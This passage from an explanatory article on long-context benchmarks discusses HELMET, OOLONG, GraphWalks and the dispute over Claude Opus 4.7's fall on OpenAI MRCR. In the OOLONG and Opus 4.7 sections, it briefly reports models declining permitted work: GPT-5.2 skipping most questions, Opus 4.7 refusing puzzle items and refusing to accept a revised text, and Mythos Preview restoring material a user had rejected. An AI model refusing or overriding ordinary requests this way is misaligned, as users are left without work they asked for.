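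The mixture did best and raised all five scores. Wan and Chen think that the reasoning exercises teach the model to link facts across documents, while the retrieval exercises teach it to pick one item out of many similar ones. The two-to-one mixture beat reasoning exercises alone by two points on average, but just over half of that lead again comes from AA-LCR. The evidence that reasoning exercises help is somewhat firmer, because scores on LongBench and FRAMES rose in every version that included reasoning exercises. The gains on FRAMES can't come from practice on the same facts, because FRAMES uses real Wikipedia articles and the exercises were about invented people.

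Scores also rose on inputs longer than the training exercises. Half the reasoning exercises were shorter than about 19,000 tokens, while AA-LCR's inputs run from 72,000 to 115,000. Qwen3-8B, the other model, gained only about one point on average. It scored 3% or less on AA-LCR before and after training, largely because it often ran out of tokens before giving an answer.

The idea of training on artificial retrieval tasks is older than LongZero. Wan and Chen cite *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks*, in which Xiong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on synthetic data to improve their retrieval. (Fine-tuning means giving a finished model some further training.)

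Training a model doesn't reliably raise its score, even on closely related questions. For comparison, Wan and Chen trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from Wikipedia articles. They padded the questions with distracting documents. The model's average score over the five benchmarks rose by almost two points, but its score on the HotpotQA part of LongBench did not improve.

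If training on a benchmark's format also improves other tasks, the model has learned something general and the higher score is deserved. Otherwise, the benchmark has become a worse measure of the wider ability. Outsiders usually can't tell which has happened because they don't know what a developer trained on. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% on the longest OpenAI MRCR conversations could reflect a general gain in handling long inputs, practice on similar conversations, or both.

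Presenting the same problem in different formats, as Ai2's StateBench does with six, helps check whether a model has learned the underlying skill. If it has, its score should drop little when the format changes. Developers can train on all six formats, but each added format makes it less likely that the model has learned only a routine for one of them.

### Running a program

Many synthetic tasks come from short programs, and short programs can solve them. The input to a Latent List item is already Python code, so a model that can run Python can simply run it. GraphWalks takes a little more work. If the variable `text` holds the list of links, this program finds the nodes at depth 2 from a3:

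```python
links = {}
for line in text.splitlines():
    a, b = line.split(" -> ")
    links.setdefault(a, set()).add(b)

seen = level = {"a3"}
for step in range(2):
    level = {b for a in level for b in links.get(a, ())} - seen
    seen = seen | level
```

On the nine-link graph used earlier to explain the task, the code correctly returns 92, c8, 5b and e1. It would work just as well on a graph of a million tokens. To write it, a model has to understand the question and read a few lines of the graph to learn the format, but it doesn't have to read the rest.

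A model can solve GraphWalks by writing a program only if the program can read the graph. When the graph is only in the model's context, the model has to copy every link into its code, which takes about as many tokens as the graph itself and soon reaches the output limit. Whether GraphWalks is trivial for a model with tools therefore depends on whether the tester also saves the input as a file.

Ghandi and colleagues studied a different kind of tool in GraphWalk, which has no connection with OpenAI's GraphWalks despite the name. Their tools let a model explore a graph one step at a time. In the first experiment, the graph was a maze on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, half of them walls, with a path of at least 15 steps to the goal. Without tools, the model saw the whole maze as text. With tools, it could ask which open cells were next to a given cell, and at the end it could ask for the connected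 path through the cells it had visited. Each model attempted ten mazes:

| Model | Solved without tools | Solved with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 10 | – |
| o4-mini | 10 | – |

The mazes were tiny, so long inputs didn't cause the failures without tools. Many of the wrong answers jumped between cells that weren't adjacent or went through walls. The tools prevented both mistakes, recorded the cells visited and assembled the final path. They also gave each cell's straight-line distance to the goal, a hint that Ghandi and colleagues say played an important role. So the improvement from one solved maze to ten doesn't mean GPT-4.1 became better at reasoning about mazes. It still had to choose where to go, and it did this well, using an average of 21 tool calls, while GPT-4.1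 nano never reached the goal with the same tools.

The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini solved every maze without tools, so writing out the steps was enough for mazes of this size. They took about 45 seconds per maze, compared with 127 seconds for GPT-4.1 with tools.

Ghandi and colleagues then gave models four general tools for random graphs, typically of 100 to 500 nodes, and asked 12 kinds of question, from simple counts to paths of several hops. They report that every model family tested did better with the tools than with the whole graph in the context, and that the advantage was greater for larger graphs.

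Some researchers don't allow tools in long-context tests, as Yen and colleagues did with LEAPS. A test meant to measure how well a model uses the text in its context can't do so if a program does the reading. A model that can run code could score 100% on GraphWalks and still lose track of what each character knows in a novel.

The case for allowing tools is that people who use these models care about the answer. Ghandi and colleagues give the example of a large company's supply chain, which often has at least hundreds of thousands of nodes and links and may not fit in any context window. An employee who traced the links by hand instead of querying the database would be doing the job badly, and it seems odd to reward a model for tracing them by reading.

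Both arguments are sound, but the second doesn't justify running GraphWalks with code. Any model that can write the eight lines above would get full marks at every length, so the test would no longer distinguish between models or measure how well they handle long inputs. A test of tool use needs material where choosing the right program is difficult. Scores with and without tools measure different abilities, so a published score means little unless the developer says whether the model had tools.

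Simple search programs also fail on tasks like NoLiMa, where the text has no fixed format and the question doesn't contain the words to look for. Banerjee and colleagues measured this by having several programs rank the passages of a million-character haystack, about 5,700 in all, by relevance to the question. They counted how many passages from the top of the ranking a model would need to read to be sure of having the needle for every question:

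| Ranking method | One-step questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 307 | 1,061 |
| Similar meaning | 104 | 920 |
| Language model that reorders the second method's results | 1 | 149 |

For one-step questions, the language model always ranked the needle first. It compares each passage directly with the question, which makes the link between being vegan and not eating fish easy to detect. For two-step questions, even this method left 149 passages to read. A model with tools would still have to work out that brandade contains fish before it could run the right search.

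## Do the scores predict performance on real documents?

The most direct way to find out is to give the same models both kinds of task and compare the results. Yen and colleagues did this in 2024 with HELMET, which they describe as the most thorough and controlled comparison of long-context models they know of. They ran 59 models on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, using one group of synthetic tasks and six groups that are closer to what people ask models to do. These are the scores of GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) and Llama 3.1 8B at 128,000 tokens:

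| Group | What the model does | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic recall | Finds values among similar needles or in a long list of pairs | 99.9 | 95.2 |
| Retrieved passages | Answers a question when only one or two of many Wikipedia passages help | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Citations | Writes a long answer and cites a passage for each sentence | 44.3 | 2.9 |
| Re-ranking | Lists the ten passages most relevant to a search, in order | 50.0 | 14.0 |
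| Learning from examples | Sorts texts into numbered categories after seeing many labelled ones | 86.3 | 83.9 |
| Long documents | Answers questions about novels and scripts | 59.3 | 43.2 |
| Summaries | Summarises a novel or a set of legal documents | 43.2 | 27.0 |

On synthetic recall, the two models look nearly equal. On citations, GPT-4o did moderately well and Llama failed almost completely.

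### How well synthetic tasks ranked the models

To measure agreement between tasks, Yen and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. It compares each model's place in two rankings. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two places and there are $n$ models, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

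Across 35 models trained to follow instructions, no synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8 with the groups of realistic tasks. The plain needle test was a weak predictor, and the average RULER score was not much better. The best synthetic predictors were RULER's harder retrieval tasks, in which other needles surround the right one. Questions over retrieved Wikipedia passages, especially those from HotpotQA, predicted the other realistic tasks better than synthetic tasks did. HotpotQA questions also have much of the convenience of a synthetic task, because a program can add any number of distracting passages.

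Yen and colleagues say the plain needle test is weak because most models scored close to either 100% or zero, so it couldn't rank the models within each cluster. Its scores could also be badly misleading for individual models. At 128,000 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro found the plain needle only 36.2% of the time but had the best re-ranking score, 59.7. Qwen2 7B found every needle but scored 5.9 on re-ranking.

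A correlation just under 0.8 may still sound high. But much of it can come from separating models that break down on long inputs from models that don't, which is easier than ranking the ones that work. HELMET's published scores for 22 models make it possible to check this. At 128,000 tokens, the synthetic recall group has a rank correlation of 0.55 with questions about long documents, and the retrieved-passages group has one of 0.86. The picture changes if we keep only the 14 models that scored above 80 on synthetic recall:

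| Predictor of long-document scores | All 22 models | 14 models with recall above 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic recall | 0.55 | −0.06 |
| Retrieved passages | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Among models that can already do the synthetic tasks, higher scores on them did not predict better answers about novels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did unusually badly on the novels, but leaving it out only changes the correlation from −0.06 to 0.05. Fourteen models are too few to rule out a modest correlation. But the comparison favors synthetic tasks, because Yen and colleagues had chosen the recall group from tasks that correlated well with realistic ones. It also favors the retrieved passages, because both they and the long-document group involve answering questions.

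This supports Yen and colleagues' recommendation to use synthetic recall as a sanity check during development. A developer who sees a score of 15 can tell that something is probably wrong, but the difference between 91 and 99 is of very little use to a buyer choosing between models.

No single realistic task could replace it, because the groups of realistic tasks often ranked models differently. Mistral Nemo, an open model, scored 14.6 on synthetic recall and 84.0 on learning from examples, while GPT-4 scored 73.5 on recall and 46.0 on learning from examples. A company that wants a model to sort customer messages by example should expect a different ranking from one that wants cited answers.

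### Problems with measuring real tasks

Realistic tasks have measurement problems that can lower their correlation with a synthetic task even when the synthetic task is good. In HELMET, GPT-4o's score on long documents rose from 41.8 at 8,000 tokens to 59.3 at 128,000. HELMET shortened each document by cutting off its end, so a short version often lacked the passage with the answer. GPT-4o's re-ranking score fell from 86.9 to 50.0 as inputs grew longer, but longer inputs also had more passages to sort, so neither trend measures the effect of length alone.

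Scores on real documents also depend on how the answers are marked. On summaries of novels at 128,000 tokens, ROUGE, a common score based on word overlap with a reference summary, gave GPT-4o 17.0 and Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, 16.4. Yen and colleagues instead had GPT-4o check whether each summary contained the facts in the reference and avoided unsupported ones, which gave scores of 32.9 and 3.1. GPT-4o mostly agreed with human judges, but it was also one of the models being tested, so it may have given higher scores to summaries in its own style.

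HELM Long Context, a Stanford leaderboard that Mai and Attia introduced in September 2025, tests ten newer models on both synthetic and realistic material. Its five tasks are OpenAI MRCR, two of RULER's question-answering tasks, multiple-choice questions about novels, and summaries of novels. The two RULER tasks, one of which draws on HotpotQA, are the ones that use real Wikipedia passages, so including them fits HELMET's findings. However, the leaderboard scores the summaries with a version of ROUGE, which barely separated GPT-4o from a tiny model in HELMET.

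Mai and Attia ran every model on the same tasks themselves, which avoids the mixture of versions and settings in developers' announcements. But they used only 100 items per task, so each accuracy score has a standard error of up to five percentage points. They also tested only ten models, which is few for judging whether one task predicts another. A rank correlation across ten models is unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds about 0.65.

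### OOLONG's two halves

HELMET's synthetic and realistic tasks differ in many ways. OOLONG, by Bertsch and colleagues, matches the two types more closely by using similar questions about artificial material in one half and real material in the other.

For the synthetic half, a program takes hundreds or thousands of short texts from existing classification datasets and gives each one a date and a user number. The model might have to say which category is most common, or whether one became more frequent after a certain date. The input doesn't include each text's category, so the model has to work it out. The researchers removed texts that two weaker models both misclassified, to keep each judgement easy.

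The realistic half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays Dungeons & Dragons. The answers come from fans' hand counts of the dice rolls and spells in each episode. Each input contains one to 24 episodes, or 55,000 to 1.3 million tokens. The players joke, argue about rules and sometimes revise what has happened, so a model can't simply divide the text into independent pieces.

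At the same length, the two halves were about equally hard for many models, which is the best evidence in this section that a synthetic test can track a realistic one. The match broke down for some strong models, and the reasons were mostly unrelated to understanding the text:

- DeepSeek-R1 scored below the random baseline on the synthetic half but beat GPT-5 nano and o4-mini on the real transcripts. In 56.3% of a sample of its responses, it gave no answer, apparently because it tried to label every text and ran out of room.
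- Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best models on the transcripts. On the synthetic half at 256,000 tokens, it reached its output limit without answering 64.0% of the time.
- GPT-5.2 did well on OpenAI MRCR but worse than the older GPT-5 on OOLONG's synthetic half, because it often declined to try. At 256,000 tokens, it attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right. GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right.

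Multiplying the two figures for each GPT model gives overall scores of about 17% and 37%. GPT-5.2 was more accurate on the questions it attempted, though those may have been the easier ones. A synthetic score can therefore mislead, because a model may respond badly to a strange, tedious task even if it could handle a real document of the same length.

OOLONG's scoring rule makes long inputs look harder in both halves of the benchmark. When the answer is a number, a model that is off by $e$ earns $0.75^e$. If a model's counts are always 2% too low, it is off by one when the right answer is 50 and earns 0.75. When the right answer is 800, it is off by 16 and earns 0.01, although its relative error is the same. Longer inputs contain more things to count, so this rule could explain some of the decline in scores with length.

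Bertsch and colleagues also checked whether questions about the transcripts require a long context. They gave GPT-5 a search tool and the ability to run code, with up to five steps to look things up. It scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read one or two whole episodes. More capable search systems might do better, but answering these questions takes more than finding a few passages. The questions are still a narrow sample of real work, since few people need to do tasks such as counting spells.

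### Anthropic's case against OpenAI MRCR

A disagreement about what synthetic scores mean became public in April 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's report on the model's safety and abilities, had included OpenAI MRCR v2 and GraphWalks in its long-context section. On 16 April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was better by most measures, but the *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) reported a steep fall on OpenAI MRCR v2.

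Boris Cherny, who works on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, replied to critics on X that Anthropic had kept the test in the system card for scientific honesty but was gradually phasing it out. His reasons were that the test adds many distractors to trick the model, which isn't how people use long inputs, and that Anthropic cares more about applied ability than about finding needles. He called GraphWalks a better signal of applied reasoning and said the company had seen Opus 4.7 do very well on long-context code.

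The table compares the two models. The GraphWalks scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8. That card lists scores for all three generations separately at each length. The OpenAI MRCR v2 scores are for the eight-needle version.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI MRCR v2, 128K–256K | 91.9% | 59.2% | – |
| OpenAI MRCR v2, 512K–1M | 78.3% | 32.2% | – |
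| GraphWalks search, 256K | 61.1% | 76.9% | 85.9% |
| GraphWalks search, 1M | 16.3% | 40.3% | 68.1% |
| GraphWalks parents, 256K | 95.4% | 93.6% | 99.3% |
| GraphWalks parents, 1M | 48.6% | 56.6% | 83.3% |

Three of the four GraphWalks scores rose from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, and the fourth fell by less than two points. The falls on OpenAI MRCR are far too large to be chance, since with about 100 conversations in each length range, a 33-point fall is nearly six standard errors. So Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at following links but much worse at returning the right one of eight similar replies.

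### Why did the score fall?

The two Claude models ran with different settings. Opus 4.6 could use up to 64,000 tokens for written reasoning, while Opus 4.7 ran at its highest effort setting, which lets the model set the amount of reasoning. *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, a review by thezvi, attributes Opus 4.6's high score to a very large reasoning budget that Opus 4.7 doesn't support. This is plausible, because a model with plenty of room can list all the matching requests before it copies one. But Opus 4.7 also set its own amount of reasoning on GraphWalks, which needs more steps, and its search scores there went up. If the explanation is right, Opus 4.7 must have used less reasoning on the MRCR questions than they needed.

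Settings also affected scores on DeepSearchQA, a test of web research. Anthropic reported 91.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Opus 4.7, with different rules for when each model condensed its earlier work. When Anthropic ran both with the same token budget and no condensing, the order reversed, with 88.7% for Opus 4.6 and 89.4% for Opus 4.7. The original gap was only 2.2 points, so this example doesn't show that settings could account for 33 points. Running Opus 4.6 on OpenAI MRCR with the newer way of reasoning would be a better test of that.

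Opus 4.7 also divides text into tokens differently, and according to Anthropic the same text can take up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. At that rate, a conversation of 800,000 tokens would grow to 1,080,000, too long for a window of a million. This might have hurt some of the longest items, depending on how Anthropic sorted them. But the score also fell on conversations of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, which would still fit in the window.

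The model may also have been less willing to do the task. thezvi quotes Lech Mazur, who runs several independent benchmarks, as finding that Opus 4.7 refused more than half the items in a word-puzzle test and scored 90.9% on those it answered, compared with 94.7% for Opus 4.6. Reluctance to answer once lowered Claude 2.1's score on the needle test. However, the system card doesn't give a refusal rate for OpenAI MRCR, and reluctance would not explain why the model did so well on GraphWalks, which is at least as tedious.

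### Did Opus 4.7 get worse at real work?

If the fall reflected a general loss of ability with long inputs, users should have noticed. The reactions that thezvi collected are divided about Opus 4.7 as a whole, but the comments on long inputs are favourable. One programmer had worked with 400,000 to 500,000 tokens of context without the model losing track, and considered it much better than Opus 4.6. Another user tests every new model on the same unpublished story, in which the characters lie to and misunderstand one another, and reported that Opus 4.7 was the first to understand it consistently. The story is 160 kilobytes, or roughly 40,000 tokens, well below the lengths where the MRCR score fell. Anthropic quotes an early tester who called the model's long-context performance the most consistent of any they had tried, but companies choose which testers to quote.

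These reports are anecdotes from people who chose to comment. They are evidence against a broad collapse in performance, which would have been hard to miss at 400,000 tokens. They are much weaker evidence against the specific loss that OpenAI MRCR measured, because people seldom ask a model for the fifth of eight poems and so wouldn't notice the loss.

Opus 4.7 also improved on office documents. OfficeQA asks questions about long reports, spreadsheets and presentations, and counts an answer as right only if it matches exactly. On its harder version, Anthropic reported 80.6% for Opus 4.7, 57.1% for Opus 4.6, 51.1% for GPT-5.4 and 42.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI MRCR had ranked Opus 4.6 first of these four and GPT-5.4 second. OfficeQA doesn't isolate long-context ability, and the gain may come partly from better reasoning or better reading of tables. But a buyer who used OpenAI MRCR to choose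 a model for office documents would have picked Opus 4.6, which scored 23.5 points below Opus 4.7 on the harder OfficeQA test.

This supports Cherny's view that the test is a poor guide to applied work. It supports his view of GraphWalks less, because nearly everything else improved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, so almost any other test would have moved in the same direction as OfficeQA. To show that GraphWalks is the better predictor, Anthropic would have to compare both tests with real tasks across many models, as HELMET did for older tests.

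### Are similar drafts unrealistic?

Cherny's objection to the form of the test has some independent support. Months before the dispute, Bertsch and colleagues had judged MRCR's questions unrealistic. But they considered its conversations realistic and the resemblance between the right reply and the distractors a strength. In HELMET, the synthetic tasks that best predicted performance on realistic tasks were those with more confusing distractors, so removing distractors to make a test more natural could make it less informative.

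Similar drafts occur in real work. A lawyer may have six versions of a contract, and a coding assistant that repeatedly edits and rereads a file has several nearly identical copies of it in its context. One user quoted by thezvi pasted a revised text into a conversation with Opus 4.7, which insisted that the text was unchanged and refused to move on. The system card for Opus 4.7 describes a related case from Anthropic's own staff, in which another model, Claude Mythos Preview, was editing a document and kept restoring material that the user had explicitly rejected in earlier rounds. Anthropic attributes this to a failure to pass information between the model and its helper agents, so it isn't a clean example of confusing two drafts. It does show that people need a model to keep track of which version is current.

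People rarely need to make the kind of request used in the test. Someone with six drafts usually wants the latest one, or wants to know what changed between two of them, and can often identify a draft by its date or content. A more realistic test could keep the near-identical drafts but use requests like these. The software-edit task in LEAPS comes closer to this.

GraphWalks is hard to defend as a more realistic replacement for OpenAI MRCR. Hardly anyone gives a model a million tokens of random hexadecimal links and asks for the nodes three steps away. Its advantage would have to be that it tests a skill used in real tasks, such as following a chain of function calls through a codebase. That's a reasonable hypothesis, but it relies on an abstract skill, and someone could defend OpenAI MRCR the same way by saying it tests whether a model can keep similar things apart and in order.

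### Dropping a test after a bad score

A developer that drops a test just after doing badly on it invites suspicion that the score was the reason. In Anthropic's favour, it published the bad scores next to the much better ones for Opus 4.6. Cherny also pointed out that the test was already missing from the system card for Mythos Preview. But Anthropic announced that model only a week before Opus 4.7, so it may well have known about the lower scores by then.

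Because of the decision, readers also can't tell whether the weakness lasted. Cherny had said future system cards would report GraphWalks and not OpenAI MRCR, and the card for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 did so. Opus 4.8 scores far higher on GraphWalks than Opus 4.7, but that doesn't show whether it recovered at telling similar replies apart, since scores on the two tests had moved in opposite directions one generation earlier. Reporting both tests for another generation or two would have taken little effort and shown whether the weakness persisted.

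OpenAI has the opposite incentive, because it created the test and its models have improved steadily on it. In September 2026 it was still reporting results, including GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores. The other company no longer publishes scores, so readers can't make a current comparison from the two companies' announcements. OpenAI MRCR is public, so outsiders can run it on both companies' models, at least for conversations that fit within the public limits.

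### Tests on real documents

Evaluators who want a test closer to real use often choose AA-LCR or LongBench v2. AA-LCR comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers. It has 100 questions about sets of real documents, such as company reports and legal texts, and a model usually has to combine information from several places to answer. LongBench v2, by Yushi Bai and colleagues, has 503 multiple-choice questions. Its texts range from 8,000 to 2 million words and include novels, financial documents, long conversations and whole codebases.

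In the April dispute, tests on real documents also disagreed about which company was ahead. When Opus 4.7 came out, Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI as the leader on AA-LCR, in a post that thezvi quotes. That agreed with OpenAI MRCR, on which GPT-5.4 beat Opus 4.7 by 79.3% to 59.2% up to 256K. But Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.4 on OfficeQA, as it had on GraphWalks. Real documents are too varied for any synthetic test to predict performance on all of them. LURCH's results fit this, since a question's source was a better guide to its difficulty than length, scope, dispersion and depth were.

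AA-LCR's rankings are also less reliable because it has only 100 questions. If two models each have a true score of 70% on questions like these, their scores in a single run can differ by up to about 13 points by chance, using the usual 95% margin. The corresponding margin for LongBench v2 is about six points. These margins are smaller when both models answer the same questions, because some questions are hard for both, but a lead of two or three points on AA-LCR is still weak evidence that one model is better.

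AA-LCR's inputs are also short by current standards. None is much longer than 115,000 tokens, so they fill at most roughly a tenth of a million-token window. A high score is therefore no evidence of how a model performs at the lengths where Opus 4.7 fell from 78.3% to 32.2%. Output limits can also distort the results, as they did for Qwen3-8B in the LongZero experiments.

LongBench v2 covers longer texts, but its multiple-choice format rewards guessing. With four options, a model that knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest scores

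$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 40.6% before Wan and Chen trained it further, which is about what a model would get if it knew only 21% of the answers and guessed the rest at random. A model that hasn't found the evidence may also improve its guess by ruling out an implausible option.

Both tests reuse a fixed set of questions, so they lack the protection against training-data leaks that generating new questions provides. LongBench v2 has been public since December 2024, and later models may have seen its questions or documents in training. Researchers can't change the length of its texts, or of the novels in NoCha, without changing other things too, so a model may score lower on longer texts because the questions are harder.
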